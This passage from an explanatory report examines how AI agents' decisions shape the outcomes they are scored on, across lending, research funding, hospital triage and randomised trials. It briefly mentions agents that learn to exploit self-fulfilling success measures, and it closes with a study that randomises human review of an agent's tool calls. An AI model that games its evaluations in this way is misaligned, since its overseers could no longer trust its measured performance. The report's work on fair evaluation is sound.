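Changing the repayment schedule can affect default in opposite directions at different times. In the Mexican experiment, doubling the minimum payment had raised default by 0.8 percentage points by the end of the 26 months. The bank then put everyone back on the same terms. By the end of 2014, more than five years later, the cumulative default rate of the group that had faced the higher minimum was about one point below the other group's 41%, though this difference is only borderline significant. The likely reason for the reversal is that higher payments strain borrowers' budgets at first but leave them with less debt. Relief in Türkiye showed a similar reversal. Three months of interest-only payments prevented one in three defaults in the first month, but delinquency rose again when full payments resumed. An agent that offered such relief to risky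 borrowers would therefore get a much better evaluation after one month than after six.

Raising a credit limit is more likely to make a favourable score wrong. An earlier experiment by the same economist, *Consumption Response to Credit Expansions* (Aydın, 2022), covered 45,307 customers of a Turkish bank. The bank's software automatically raised limits for customers who passed tests of expected profit and risk, and the experiment added a random condition to this rule. The average increase was $1,600, or 145% of monthly income. Customers borrowed and spent 11 cents of each extra dollar in the first quarter, and 28 cents by the third year. Even customers far below their old limits borrowed more. They had all passed the bank's risk checks, so the extra debt may not have caused many defaults. But the software's decision soon made its own forecast out of date, because it had assessed these customers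 when they owed less.

The evidence on default itself comes from riskier borrowers. Adams, Einav and Levin estimated that borrowing an extra $1,000 raised a given car buyer's rate of default by 16%. In *Unveiling the villain*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese platform for small online loans, a market where annual rates typically exceed 100%. In 2016 the platform raised some borrowers' credit limits by an average of more than 2,000 yuan, about twice its average loan. Those borrowers' probability of being at least 60 days late rose by 5.7 percentage points compared with other borrowers.

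That average combines effects in opposite directions. The higher limit raised serious delinquency by 8.1 points among people who had spent nothing on financial education or similar products in the previous year, but the estimated effect was a reduction of 2.7 points among those who had spent something. Such spending is a crude measure of financial knowledge and may also reflect income, so the difference may not show that credit helps people who know how to use it. The experiment was also less clean than the Mexican one because the platform chose whose limits to raise. Fu and colleagues made the groups comparable afterwards by randomly dropping some borrowers from the data, but differences they could not observe may account for part of the effect.

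Researchers know little about who receives automatic increases. According to *Automated Credit Limit Increases and Consumer Welfare* (2026), most datasets do not distinguish increases initiated by banks from those requested by customers. A customer may ask for a higher limit because of money trouble, so a rise in default after such requests is weak evidence of what an agent would cause by raising limits unasked. Australia prohibits unsolicited increases.

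### What reject inference can and cannot repair

Lenders have long known that their repayment records omit the people they turned away. Reject inference means guessing how those people would have repaid. Suppose a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 56 of them default. An analyst fits a model to the 700 and uses it to predict the repayment of the other 300. The analyst may raise the predicted risk somewhat, on the grounds that loan officers had reasons for refusing these people that the file does not show. Suppose the resulting default rate is 15%, or 45 of the 300. The analyst adds these invented outcomes to the real ones and fits a new model to all 1,000 applicants.

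How well this works depends on how closely refused applicants resemble approved ones with the same features. But even a perfect guess only supplies missing outcomes. In the example of the two identical groups, the lender refuses nobody, so no outcomes are missing, and the second group's score is still four points too high. The error is in the observed outcomes, which reject inference leaves unchanged.

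Reject inference can spread the error to refused applicants. If the lender had refused some people similar to those in the second group, the analyst would infer that 14% of them would have defaulted too. That figure holds only for the more expensive loan, and on standard terms it would have been 10%. Any estimate of how a refused applicant would have repaid therefore has to specify the loan terms.

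Instead of guessing whether refused applicants would have repaid, some lenders look up how they repaid loans from other lenders. Those loans often have worse terms. In a Mexican household survey that Castellanos and colleagues analysed, loans from sources other than banks cost an average of 291% a year, 86 points more than bank loans, and borrowers had about half as long to repay them. Someone who defaulted on such a loan might well have repaid a bank loan.

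### Simulated lending markets

Lending decisions can also change who applies later. No standard credit dataset shows this, because each was collected under a single approval rule. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a simulated market. Applicants who receive a loan and repay it become wealthier, and people's later applications depend on their wealth and on past approvals. A group that the lender keeps refusing gradually stops applying.

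Palit and colleagues tested agents that learn by trial and error to make a profit while treating two groups fairly. One agent aimed to approve creditworthy applicants from both groups at equal rates. It met this target early, but 15% to 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. Another agent aimed for equal wealth between the groups. It closed the wealth gap, served nearly everyone and kept about two-thirds of the maximum profit. An evaluator who looked only at decisions about current applicants could have approved of the first agent, because people who had stopped applying no longer appeared in the data.

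Repayment is simpler in this market than in the experiments. Each simulated person has a fixed probability of default that doesn't change even if they are approved for a loan or grow wealthier. The agent's decisions change the mix of applicants, but a more expensive loan cannot cause a default. A score that correctly predicted each person's default probability would therefore stay correct however the lender used it, and the agent with the self-confirming 14% score could not exist in this market.

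## Do research bets succeed because they were chosen?

Choosing a research project usually improves its chances, even when the choice was poor. A grant pays for equipment and staff. Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* describes how swings in funding affect whom scientists hire, how they spend their time and what they plan to study. A grant can also bring prestige, which may help its holder win the next one. A funder that has publicly backed a project may also stick with it through failures that would have ended another. A favourable forecast therefore tends to be self-fulfilling.

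Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals and an agent chooses 100 of them. Half of the chosen projects succeed, compared with 10% of the other 900, whose applicants carry on without the money. The agent seems to have excellent judgement. But suppose funding adds 35 percentage points to any project's chance of success. Then the chosen projects would have succeeded 15% of the time without funding, and the rejected ones 45% of the time with it. The choice itself was worth five points, and the fair comparison is with randomly funded projects, which would succeed about 45% of the time. (A draw from all 1,000 proposals would include some of the agent's picks, which raises the figure to 45.5%.)

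An agent that chose its 100 proposals at random would look almost as good. Of those proposals, 45.5% would succeed, compared with 10.5% of the rest, and the agent's AUC would be 0.63 instead of 0.65. Even if an agent's picks were five points worse than the projects it rejected, 40% of the picks would succeed, compared with 10% of the rejected projects.

The five points also add nothing to the total number of successes. With the agent's choices, 50 funded and 90 unfunded projects succeed, for a total of 140. The expected total with the lottery is also 140, because funding adds 35 successes whichever projects receive it. Better picking improves the funder's own hit rate, but to produce more successful research, the agent would have to find projects that benefit more than usual from funding.

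An agent that does the research itself adds another link. Imagine two equally promising directions, in each of which any single experiment has a 0.2% chance of a breakthrough. The agent picks one, runs 1,000 experiments there and runs ten in the other. Its pick has an 86% chance of producing a breakthrough and the alternative has a 2% chance, so the agent will probably appear to have chosen well. (A later section covers agents that learn to exploit this.)

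### Applicants just above and just below the line

The 35 points are invented. To estimate the real effect of funding, researchers often compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should be about equally promising. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) makes this comparison for a Dutch programme that awards €250,000 grants to recent PhD graduates. The "Matthew effect" is the tendency of early success to bring more success.

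Later, 26% of the narrow winners won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers. After eight years, the winners had received about €180,000 more in grants than the losers, not counting the first one. They were also more likely to have become full professors by 2018 (28% against 19%).

Part of the gap arose because only 40% of the losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the winners. But even among applicants, winners succeeded more often, at about 44% compared with 25% for losers. This comparison is less reliable than the others, because losers who try again may differ from losers who don't.

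Yet Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the funding line, so the first grant apparently didn't lead to later grants by improving the winners' research. It may have done so by giving them prestige, or more time to write a good proposal. An agent judged by its applicants' later grants or professorships would therefore get credit for spotting talent when it had partly created the success. If the funder counted publications instead, this distortion would be small.

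The Dutch result may be unusually large. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on 109,624 applications to fourteen programmes, run by six funders in Europe and North America. Overall, 26% of applicants who had won early funding later won more, compared with 15% of those who had not. Among applicants close to the funding cutoff, the rates were 20% and 18%. On these figures, the early grant accounts for only about two points of the 11-point gap, and differences between the applicants account for the rest. In the invented example, funding accounted for 35 of the 40 points.

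That estimate is rough because only 1,699 applicants were close to the line, which gives a margin of error of nearly four points, and most of the programmes had no strict cut-off. Traag and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all the applications. In that model, the effect came mainly from applicants' own decisions about whether to apply again. An average applicant had a 36% chance of applying again within five years after winning and a 29% chance after losing. Earlier funding did not clearly raise later review scores. The effect was weaker at Canada's federal health research funder, perhaps because it offers bridge grants to strong applicants who narrowly miss out.

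Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, also found little effect on output. They studied all applications for standard research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to one additional publication over five years, an increase of 7%. They attribute this to a competitive funding market, in which researchers who are denied an NIH grant can turn to other sources.

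If so, the 7% is the effect of winning this particular grant, and having no funding at all could have a much larger effect. This matters for AI agents because several funders could adopt the same one. Applicants it rejected would then have nowhere else to apply, and the agent's decisions would probably affect output far more than a single funder's do today.

Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, found a similar pattern among 814 applicants to Britain's Medical Research Council. Winners later received more research income than unsuccessful applicants, but overall they did not have significantly more publications or citations. Among women, however, winners were cited more. Interviews suggested that this may be because the awards gave women protected research time and good maternity provision.

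Stavropoulou and Viney did not use a funding line but weighted winners and losers to make them alike in age, earlier funding and other recorded characteristics. The winners may therefore still have been more promising in ways that nobody recorded. The study also excluded 45 losers who had won an early-career award elsewhere. This makes for a cleaner comparison between having an award and not having one, but it removes some of the strongest losers and may make the award look more useful than it was.

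Wang, Jones and Wang concluded in 2019 that early-career scientists who narrowly missed a grant later had more impact than those who narrowly won one. Differences in who kept applying may explain this result, which is popularly read as showing that failure makes researchers stronger. Traag and colleagues found the same difference among people who applied again five years later, but it disappeared when they included everyone who had been close to the funding cutoff. They suspect that rejected applicants tend to try again only if their work is well cited, while funded applicants try again regardless. An evaluator who followed only the people still applying could conclude that rejecting scientists improves their work.

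### Whether reviewers can pick winners

If funding adds little to output, differences in output between projects must come mostly from the projects and the people. Good evidence suggests that NIH reviewers can predict some of these differences. Among 137,215 grants that the NIH awarded from 1980 to 2008, a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, after controlling for the field, the year, and the applicant's publication record, experience and institution. All the projects received a grant, so winning one cannot explain the difference.

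But a comparison of funded projects can't show how rejected ones would have done with the same money, or how much the money helped. It is also risky to extend the pattern to rejected proposals. About 1% of the grants were exceptions, with scores so poor that the NIH would normally have turned them down, and among these, worse scores went with more citations. Officials had presumably noticed something in these proposals that the reviewers had missed, so these grants are a poor guide to the proposals that officials left unfunded.

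The reviewers were also much better at distinguishing excellent proposals from very good ones than at ranking the rest. The NIH scores proposals from 0 (best) to 100. Grants scored near 0 produced about 0.05 more papers in the most-cited 0.1% than grants scored near 10, enough to double the average. Between scores of 20 and 30, the difference was only 0.0004. An agent could therefore be good at finding exceptional projects and still do no better than chance on proposals near a funding line.

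### Investors and lotteries

Venture capitalists choose start-ups and then help to run them, so their record also mixes judgement with influence. In *How Smart Is Smart Money?*, Sørensen (2007) studied why companies with more experienced investors are more likely to go public. His method relies on the fact that an investor's choice of companies depends on which other investors and companies are in the market. A strong rival may win the best company, but the rival's presence should not change how much an investor's advice helps the company that investor does get. Sørensen found that selection and influence both mattered, and that selection explained almost twice as much of the difference.

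The result depends on that assumption about rivals, which could fail if, for example, competing investors also back competing products. It also concerns an investor's goal, which differs from a public funder's. An investor can profit by owning a company that would have succeeded anyway, but a public funder gains little by paying for research that someone else would have funded.

Funding lotteries can separate the two effects more directly. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has for years drawn lots among eligible proposals for its Explorer Grants, and Traag and colleagues suggest deciding at random on applications close to the funding line. Suppose an agent scores every proposal before such a draw and the funder keeps the scores secret. Comparing the winners it scored highly with the other winners would measure the agent's judgement, because all of them have the same backing. The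 funder could also measure the effect of the grant by comparing winners with losers.

A funder would need about 1,600 funded projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 50% and 45%, and few programmes are that large. If the lottery includes only borderline proposals, its results also may not apply to the strongest ones, where the NIH's reviewers did best.

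### AI systems that choose research ideas

The funder La Caixa already uses language models to identify proposals that are unlikely to succeed, with a quick human review to catch mistakes, according to *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026). Evaluators often test such models by comparing their ratings with experts' scores, as *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) does. This avoids the performative effect only because it ignores what happened to the research. Experts' scores are also an unreliable standard, since different reviewers' scores had a correlation of only 0.2 across about 4,000 social science proposals.

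In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which of two papers from the same field and period had more citations. Their best model was right 82.7% of the time, and 83.1% of the time on papers published after its training period. But citations depend partly on who wrote a paper and how widely they promoted it, so the researchers also tested pairs linked to the same academic and, separately, pairs on closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the models had learned more than which names and subjects are popular. The researchers acknowledge that these checks cannot remove every bias in citations.

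The researchers then used one of these models to train another system to propose ideas. Three other language models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version about 80% of the time, but nobody carried the ideas out.

Benchmark results are a more objective test than citations, though they still depend on effort. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a system to predict which of two methods from published AI papers had performed better. It was right for 77% of 1,585 pairs. On 45 pairs about language processing, it was right for 64.4%, compared with 48.9% for panels of five experts, a difference of seven pairs.

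Both methods in each pair came from the same paper, and such papers often compare the researchers' own new method with older ones. Researchers have good reason to work harder on their own method, so it may win partly because of that extra work. Wen and colleagues found that their system was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had, so it had not simply learned to favour new methods. But this finding doesn't rule out an effect of effort on the results themselves.

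*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used public leaderboards instead. Its small trained model predicted which of two ideas did better 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The two ideas can come from different teams, so a team with more computing power could win with the weaker idea. Leaderboards also omit ideas that nobody thought worth trying.

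Estimates of an untested idea's impact can reflect old funding decisions. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) estimates the impact of AI-generated ideas from the citations of similar existing papers. The AI ideas scored 0.387 on average, compared with 0.492 for human papers that built on the same starting papers. A good idea in a neglected field gets a low score because few people have worked there. The measure is also weak for individual ideas. In a test on human papers, its correlation with their actual citation scores was 0.155.

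*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) came closest to giving ideas equal backing. The study randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea about language processing, written by either a human expert or an AI system. The researchers weren't told which. Each had three months and spent about 100 hours on the work. They could change experimental details but not the central method. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

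Before anyone carried out the ideas, reviewers gave the AI ideas an average overall score of 5.4 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.6. Afterwards, the averages were 3.4 and 4.0. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more, but the final difference could be due to chance. The AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current systems' ideas. More important for evaluators, scores before and after were only weakly related in most cases. The AI ideas that reviewers had found most exciting even tended to turn out less exciting.

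| Study | Measure of success | Who decided how much effort each idea got |
|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Citations | The papers' authors and their funders |
| Wen and colleagues, main test | Benchmark results within a paper | The paper's authors, and those of the older methods |
| Mule and colleagues | Leaderboard results | The teams that tried each idea |
| Si and colleagues | Expert reviews of finished projects | The experimenters, who set the same terms for all |

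Si and colleagues compared sources of ideas but did not test an AI system's choices among them. Wen and colleagues tested a system's choices on 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for a related study of AI-generated ideas. The system predicted the better idea 63.6% of the time. Its predictions could not affect the projects, so this is evidence of skill in picking, though the sample is small. None of these studies follows an AI agent that chooses projects and then directs money or its own effort to them, so none shows how much of such an agent's success comes from picking well and how much from the support it gives.

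## How can randomisation recover a fair score?

An evaluator can separate an agent's judgement from its influence by randomising. If a coin toss decides which patients the agent may affect, the two groups are alike on average, so a difference in outcomes too large to be luck must come from the agent. The evaluator learns different things depending on what they randomise.

| What chance decides | Score it yields | Result for the triage agent |
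|---|---|---|
| Who has access to the agent | Policy value | 46 deaths per 1,000 patients with the agent, 76 without |
| Whose forecasts staff never see (a holdout) | Baseline forecast accuracy | Precision 30%, recall 79% |
| Which action each patient receives | Outcome under each action | Death rate of flagged patients: 30% with usual care, 15% with extra care |

The same randomisation can serve as both an access trial and a holdout. The trial measures policy value, but it measures baseline forecast accuracy only if the hospital also has the agent's forecasts for the control group. The hospital can run the agent on that group during the trial, hiding and storing the forecasts, or it can work them out afterwards.

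Randomising the action itself is the most intrusive design, but it can also score agents that nobody has deployed. Suppose the hospital tosses a coin for each of 1,000 patients to decide who gets extra care. Of the 200 patients the triage agent would flag, 100 on average get extra care, and 15 of those die. Of the 800 it would not flag, 400 on average get usual care, and eight of those die. These 500 patients received the care the agent would have chosen, and 23 of them die, which implies 46 deaths per 1,000 under its policy. The evaluator can sort the same records by the rival agent's flags. If 18 of the 500 matching patients die, that implies 36 deaths per 1,000. With so few deaths, chance could easily hide the difference between the agents, so a real trial would have to be much larger.

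### Silent running

Before deployment, a hospital can measure baseline forecast accuracy without randomising anything. It runs the agent on current patients, hides the output from staff and waits for the outcomes. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* calls this a silent trial and defines it as testing a model in its intended setting without affecting patient care. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes how a children's hospital did this for six months in 2024 with a model that predicted how long heart patients would stay. The hospital hid the predictions for 1,052 admissions from clinicians and compared them with the actual stays. If staff had seen the forecasts, they might have planned discharges around them.

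Silent running is also easier to get approved than a trial. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, radiologists never saw the AI system's output, so managers could approve the test as a service evaluation. However, the scoping review found huge variation in how researchers run silent trials and what they measure, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

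A silent trial cannot show whether the agent will help anyone. The triage agent and its mirror would get identical scores, even though one saves lives when used and the other causes deaths. *AI as an intervention* therefore treats silent trials as preparation for an expensive randomised trial. Silent trials are also useful before an update. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sepsis model whose new version runs silently for seven days before release. A week is long enough to notice wildly wrong scores but too short to check forecasts of death within 30 days.

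### When one patient's bed is another's loss

Tossing a coin for each patient works well if one patient's care doesn't affect another's, but it can badly mislead evaluators on a ward with a fixed number of nurses. Suppose 100 of the triage agent's 200 flagged patients get extra care and the other 100 are held out. Extra care reduces deaths in the first group from 30 to 15. But the nurses now have less time for the held-out patients, and 35 of them die instead of 30. An evaluator who compares 15 deaths with 35 will credit the agent with preventing 20. The net gain was only ten, because extra care prevented 15 deaths but led to five more among the held-out patients. The holdout also overstates the agent's baseline precision, at 35% instead of 30%.

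*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) notes that such competition is likely when an algorithm encourages the use of a limited resource. In that case, it recommends randomising whole groups or sites, so that people with and without the algorithm are unlikely to affect each other. If some wards use the agent for everyone and others for no one, comparing them captures both the 15 lives saved and the five lost.

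This kind of trial, called a cluster trial, needs more patients, because patients on the same ward share staff and habits and so tend to have similar outcomes. The usual formula multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per cluster and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 100 patients per ward, a correlation of 0.01 nearly doubles the number required.

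A two-level design can also measure the interference. The evaluator randomly assigns each site a share of cases, say 25% or 75%, and then randomly picks that share of the site's cases to receive the agent's help. If patients who don't receive this help die more often at the 75% sites, the agent's help for others is probably harming them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes this design as the typical remedy for interference. It also argues that a judge's tendency to follow risk scores depends partly on the design of the experiment, whereas most studies of judges who receive these scores assume that each judge's tendency is fixed. If so, a trial measures the agent's value to people working under trial conditions, who may follow it more or less often than they otherwise would.

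Clinicians may also learn from the agent and then treat their control patients differently. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* proposes randomly staggering when each decision-maker starts and stops receiving the algorithm's help. This should make it easier to see how the effect changes as they get used to the algorithm, and whether any of it lasts after the help stops.

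In the more common stepped-wedge trial, every site starts without the agent and the sites switch to it in random order. This design is attractive because every site eventually gets the agent. The trials of live and silent alerts covered earlier used it or something close to it. Fosset and colleagues cite a trial by Manz and colleagues in which doctors received predictions of cancer patients' deaths, along with nudges to talk to those patients about their goals for care. The doctors had more of these conversations with high-risk patients. This increase is a gain in policy value if conversations are the goal, but it doesn't show whether patients lived longer or better.

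The pandemic made the result of the Saudi sepsis trial depend heavily on statistical adjustment. Fosset and colleagues are therefore too optimistic in believing that a stepped-wedge design effectively rules out bias from trends over time.

Their main complaint about conventional trials is that they are slow. By the time a trial ends, the hospital may have replaced the model being tested. They recommend adaptive trials, in which a new version can join as an additional arm and an old one can leave. They do not accept monitoring as a substitute, because records of patients' outcomes after deployment contain no comparison group. An agent may stay accurate but no longer benefit patients, because clinicians have gradually stopped acting on its alerts.

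### What a holdout costs

Withholding a useful agent's output can lead to deaths. To estimate the triage agent's precision to within five percentage points, the hospital needs about 320 flagged patients in the holdout, or 1,600 patients altogether. Extra care would have saved 48 of those 320. If extra care prevented only a sixth of deaths, roughly what the studies of live alerts found, it would have saved about 16. With the mirror agent, the same holdout would save 96 lives, because the held-out patients would keep their usual care. The hospital does not know at the start which kind of agent it has, which is a strong reason to accept a holdout, but that reason weakens as evidence of benefit builds up.

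*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) goes further and argues that it is often unethical not to have a holdout. Patients' risks change over time, so a hospital must eventually update its risk score. If it updates the score from records that the score has already influenced, the resulting errors affect every patient. With a holdout, only the held-out patients go without the score, and everyone else gets a better one.

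The size of the holdout is hard to choose because a small one produces an inaccurate score and a large one leaves many people without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, with a suitable size, the total loss from these two effects grows no faster than N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. With eight times as many patients, the loss is then at most about four times as large, whereas it grows eightfold under any method that leaves a constant average error. Holdouts are therefore easiest to justify in large health systems. In its simplest form, the proof assumes that a more accurate score leads to better care, which is false for the mirror agent.

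Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk but has slight risks of its own, so doctors use the score to decide who should take it. For women in the holdout, nobody would calculate the score at the first scan. Doctors could still prescribe them aspirin by following the best practice that doesn't use the score, but the choice of who gets it would be somewhat less accurate.

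Some companies already use holdouts. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Two groups reported that they deliberately took no action on a small share of cases. One called these cases "control traffic" because the system makes predictions for them that nobody acts on.

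Two other groups knew that their interventions hid the outcomes they needed, but said that regulation and business risk prevented them from withholding action. A participant in one group explained that a missed problem is worse than a false alarm, which makes withholding action look especially risky. That group instead asked customers afterwards whether the intervention had been appropriate. This is cheaper, but a customer whose machine did not break down may not know whether it would have. Elsewhere, slow feedback was an obstacle, and teams prioritised building models over running expensive experiments that would probably find small effects. Seven focus groups are too few to show how common holdouts are, and none came from a hospital.

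Random decisions are harder to justify than hidden forecasts. A patient in a holdout gets the care that doctors would have chosen anyway, while a borrower in a pricing experiment may pay more by chance. The lenders in South Africa and Mexico did randomise interest rates, but in many settings the law or an ethics committee would forbid such experiments. An institution can reduce the harm by randomising only borderline cases, though the results may not apply to other cases.

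### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

An evaluator may first want to know whether predictions affect outcomes at all. In July 2026, Gower-Winter and Krempl published a test for this that an institution can run before it has trained a model, while it is still collecting data. It has three steps:

1. For each case, toss a fair coin to choose a positive or negative prediction, ignoring everything known about the case.
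2. Let people act on the prediction, and record the outcome.
3. Compare the outcome rates of the two groups with a chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts are from those expected if both groups had the same rate.

If chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 5% of the time, the evaluator concludes that predictions change outcomes. The coin toss is essential because patients who a real model predicts will die are more likely to die than the others, even if nobody reads the predictions.

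Gower-Winter and Krempl also give a formula for the number of cases needed in each group:

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²],

where a and b are the outcome rates after negative and positive predictions, and 3.841 is the critical value, which the chi-squared statistic must reach for a significant result. With rates of 10% and 15%, the sum is 0.25 and the difference is 0.05, so N is 3.841 × 0.4375 / 0.005, or about 336. With rates of 10% and 11%, it is about 7,200. Reducing the difference to a fifth multiplies the sample by more than 20, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

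These samples are too small for a reliable test. Gower-Winter and Krempl derive the formula by putting the average counts into the chi-squared statistic and setting the result equal to the critical value. In real samples, the statistic will fall below that value about half the time, and the test will then miss a real effect. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of finding a real effect (80% power). That takes about twice as many cases, or roughly 690 per group for the larger difference and 14,750 for the smaller.

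With any fixed number of cases, some effects are too small to detect. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the ranges where this happens "regions of indistinguishability". With 1,000 cases per group and an outcome rate of 10% in one group, the region covers rates between about 7.5% and 12.8% in the other, even by their lenient formula. In the Mexican credit-card experiment, a ten-point change in the interest rate moved the default rate by only 0.84 percentage points, from about 19%. Detecting this would take about 16,500 customers per group by the same formula, and twice that for 80% power. The experiment was large enough, but a small lender could never run such a test.

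Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that it may be inappropriate to deploy models whose effect is too subtle to test at an acceptable cost. That seems too strict if the only worry is a misleading score, since an effect of less than one percentage point will barely change the agent's measured accuracy. The effect on people may still matter, because 0.84 percentage points is 8,400 defaults among a million borrowers.

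They tried the test on six public datasets with simulated effects, using a tenth of the cases in each. It generally worked well with large datasets and strong effects, but missed many effects in a breast-cancer dataset where a tenth was only 57 cases. It was more consistent than Adam and colleagues' method, which is based on changes in a model's true positive rate after deployment and can misidentify outside drift as a performative effect.

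Gower-Winter and Krempl used real data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed some recommended items at random. Placement on the left or right of the page affected clicks in the men's section but had no detectable effect in the women's. The effect in the men's section was so small that they detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000. Placement is an action rather than a prediction, so the example tests the statistical method more than the idea that predictions change outcomes.

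Even in a very large sample, a negative result does not prove that predictions have no effect, because the test compares overall rates and opposite effects on different people can cancel out. In the Chinese lending study, higher credit limits seemed to have opposite effects on two groups of borrowers, so the average effect could have been zero with a different mix of borrowers.

The test also can't be used where the potential harm is greatest. To find out whether forecasts of death are self-fulfilling, a hospital would have to tell doctors that randomly chosen patients were about to die. Doctors would soon notice that many forecasts made no sense and stop following them, so the test would underestimate how much a model they trusted would influence them.

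### Using both arms of a treatment trial

Hospitals sometimes randomise an existing treatment for other reasons, and evaluators can use the results to score a model. They can use the control group to measure how well the model predicts outcomes without the treatment, but this discards perhaps half the data. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) shows that using both groups instead can lead a hospital to choose the wrong model.

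Suppose a hospital tests whether phone calls after discharge prevent readmissions, with 1,000 patients in each arm. It also wants to choose between two models. In each arm, each model flags a different 200 patients. Without calls, 60 of the patients flagged by model A are readmitted, as are 50 of those flagged by model B and 12 of the other 600. Calls reduce readmissions among the patients flagged by model A from 60 to 15 and make no difference to anyone else.

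| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC in the control arm | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| AUC in the treated arm | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Average of the two | 0.58 | 0.68 |

Model A is better at predicting readmission without calls, but model B has the better average score. A hospital that relied on the average would stop calling the 200 patients whom the calls help and instead call 200 whom they do not help. Calculating a single AUC from all 2,000 patients would add another source of bias, because it would also compare treated patients with untreated ones.

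Chen and colleagues derive the condition for this mistake. For each model, they calculate the covariance between its ranking of patients and the treatment's effect on each patient's probability of the outcome. The effect is negative for people whom the treatment protects, so a model that ranks those people highly has a low covariance. The model with the higher average is the wrong choice if its lead is smaller than β times the amount by which its covariance exceeds the other model's. β is π/[μ(1 − μ)], where π is the share of patients treated and μ is the outcome rate among them. In the example, model B leads by 0.10, and β times the difference in covariance is 0.16, so B is the wrong choice. If the model with the higher average has a covariance no higher than the other's, it is the right choice.

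Chen and colleagues correct for this by reweighting the treated patients to resemble an untreated group, using two methods. The first leaves out the treated patients' outcomes and uses the control arm to estimate each patient's risk of readmission without treatment. This risk is 30% for model A's 200 treated patients, so each counts as 0.3 of a readmission and 0.7 of a non-readmission, making 60 readmissions in total. The second starts from the 15 readmissions that occurred and adds the estimated 45 that the calls prevented (22.5% of 200 patients), which also gives 60. They average the AUCs from the two methods, then combine the result with the control arm's AUC.

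In simulations with 200 patients, reweighting usually estimated the AUC more accurately than using the control arm alone. The advantage shrank when the estimates of risk and treatment effect were poor. Chen and colleagues also used laboratory results for 15,806 patients with urinary infections, which showed whether each infection resisted each of two antibiotics. With one antibiotic as the treatment and the other as the control, they knew the true outcome under both. In samples of up to 1,000 patients, reweighting ranked 31 models more accurately than using the control arm alone, while simple averaging ranked them less accurately.

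They then applied the method to a real trial of phone calls at Michigan Medicine, an American academic hospital, with 1,518 discharged patients. The hospital wanted to know whether a model from the software company Epic predicted readmission better than LACE, the index it already used. Comparing the two on the control arm alone required a trial of more than 1,000 patients for 80% power. Simple averaging needed nearly 500, and reweighting about 200. The comparison counts how often each method declared Epic's model better, but not how often it would favour a model that was no better. A sample of 200 is also small for estimating each patient's risk and treatment effect.

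The Michigan trial avoided some of the usual ethical and practical obstacles. Because the calls were already part of the hospital's work, its review board classified the trial as quality improvement and waived the consent requirement. Pausing all the calls would also have given a fair test, but the hospital would have had to find other work for the team that made them. Randomising the calls kept the team busy, though some patients went without one.

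### Randomising reviews during an AI agent's run

The designs so far treat each case as one decision. An AI agent that handles a customer's order may take dozens of steps, and a supervisor can intervene at any of them. The final outcome then reflects both the agent's work and the supervisor's corrections. If supervisors mostly check steps that look risky, checked runs may fail more often than unchecked ones even when checking helps.

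*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) randomises the intervention at each step. Whenever the agent proposes to use a tool, such as one that cancels an order, the system records the proposal and everything that has happened so far. A coin toss then decides whether a reviewer checks the proposal or the agent goes ahead. The run continues, with a new coin toss at each later proposal, until the task succeeds or fails.

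Sawarni and colleagues use the data to estimate three effects. Suppose the question is whether to review order cancellations:

- The effect of one review when coin tosses still decide the later ones. A later review may catch the same mistake, which would make this one less valuable.
- The effect of one review when no others follow, so that nobody else can catch the mistake.
- The policy gain, which is the success rate when a reviewer checks every cancellation minus the success rate when nobody reviews anything.

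A review can change what the agent does next and how many cancellations it proposes, so the effects of individual reviews do not simply add up to the policy gain.

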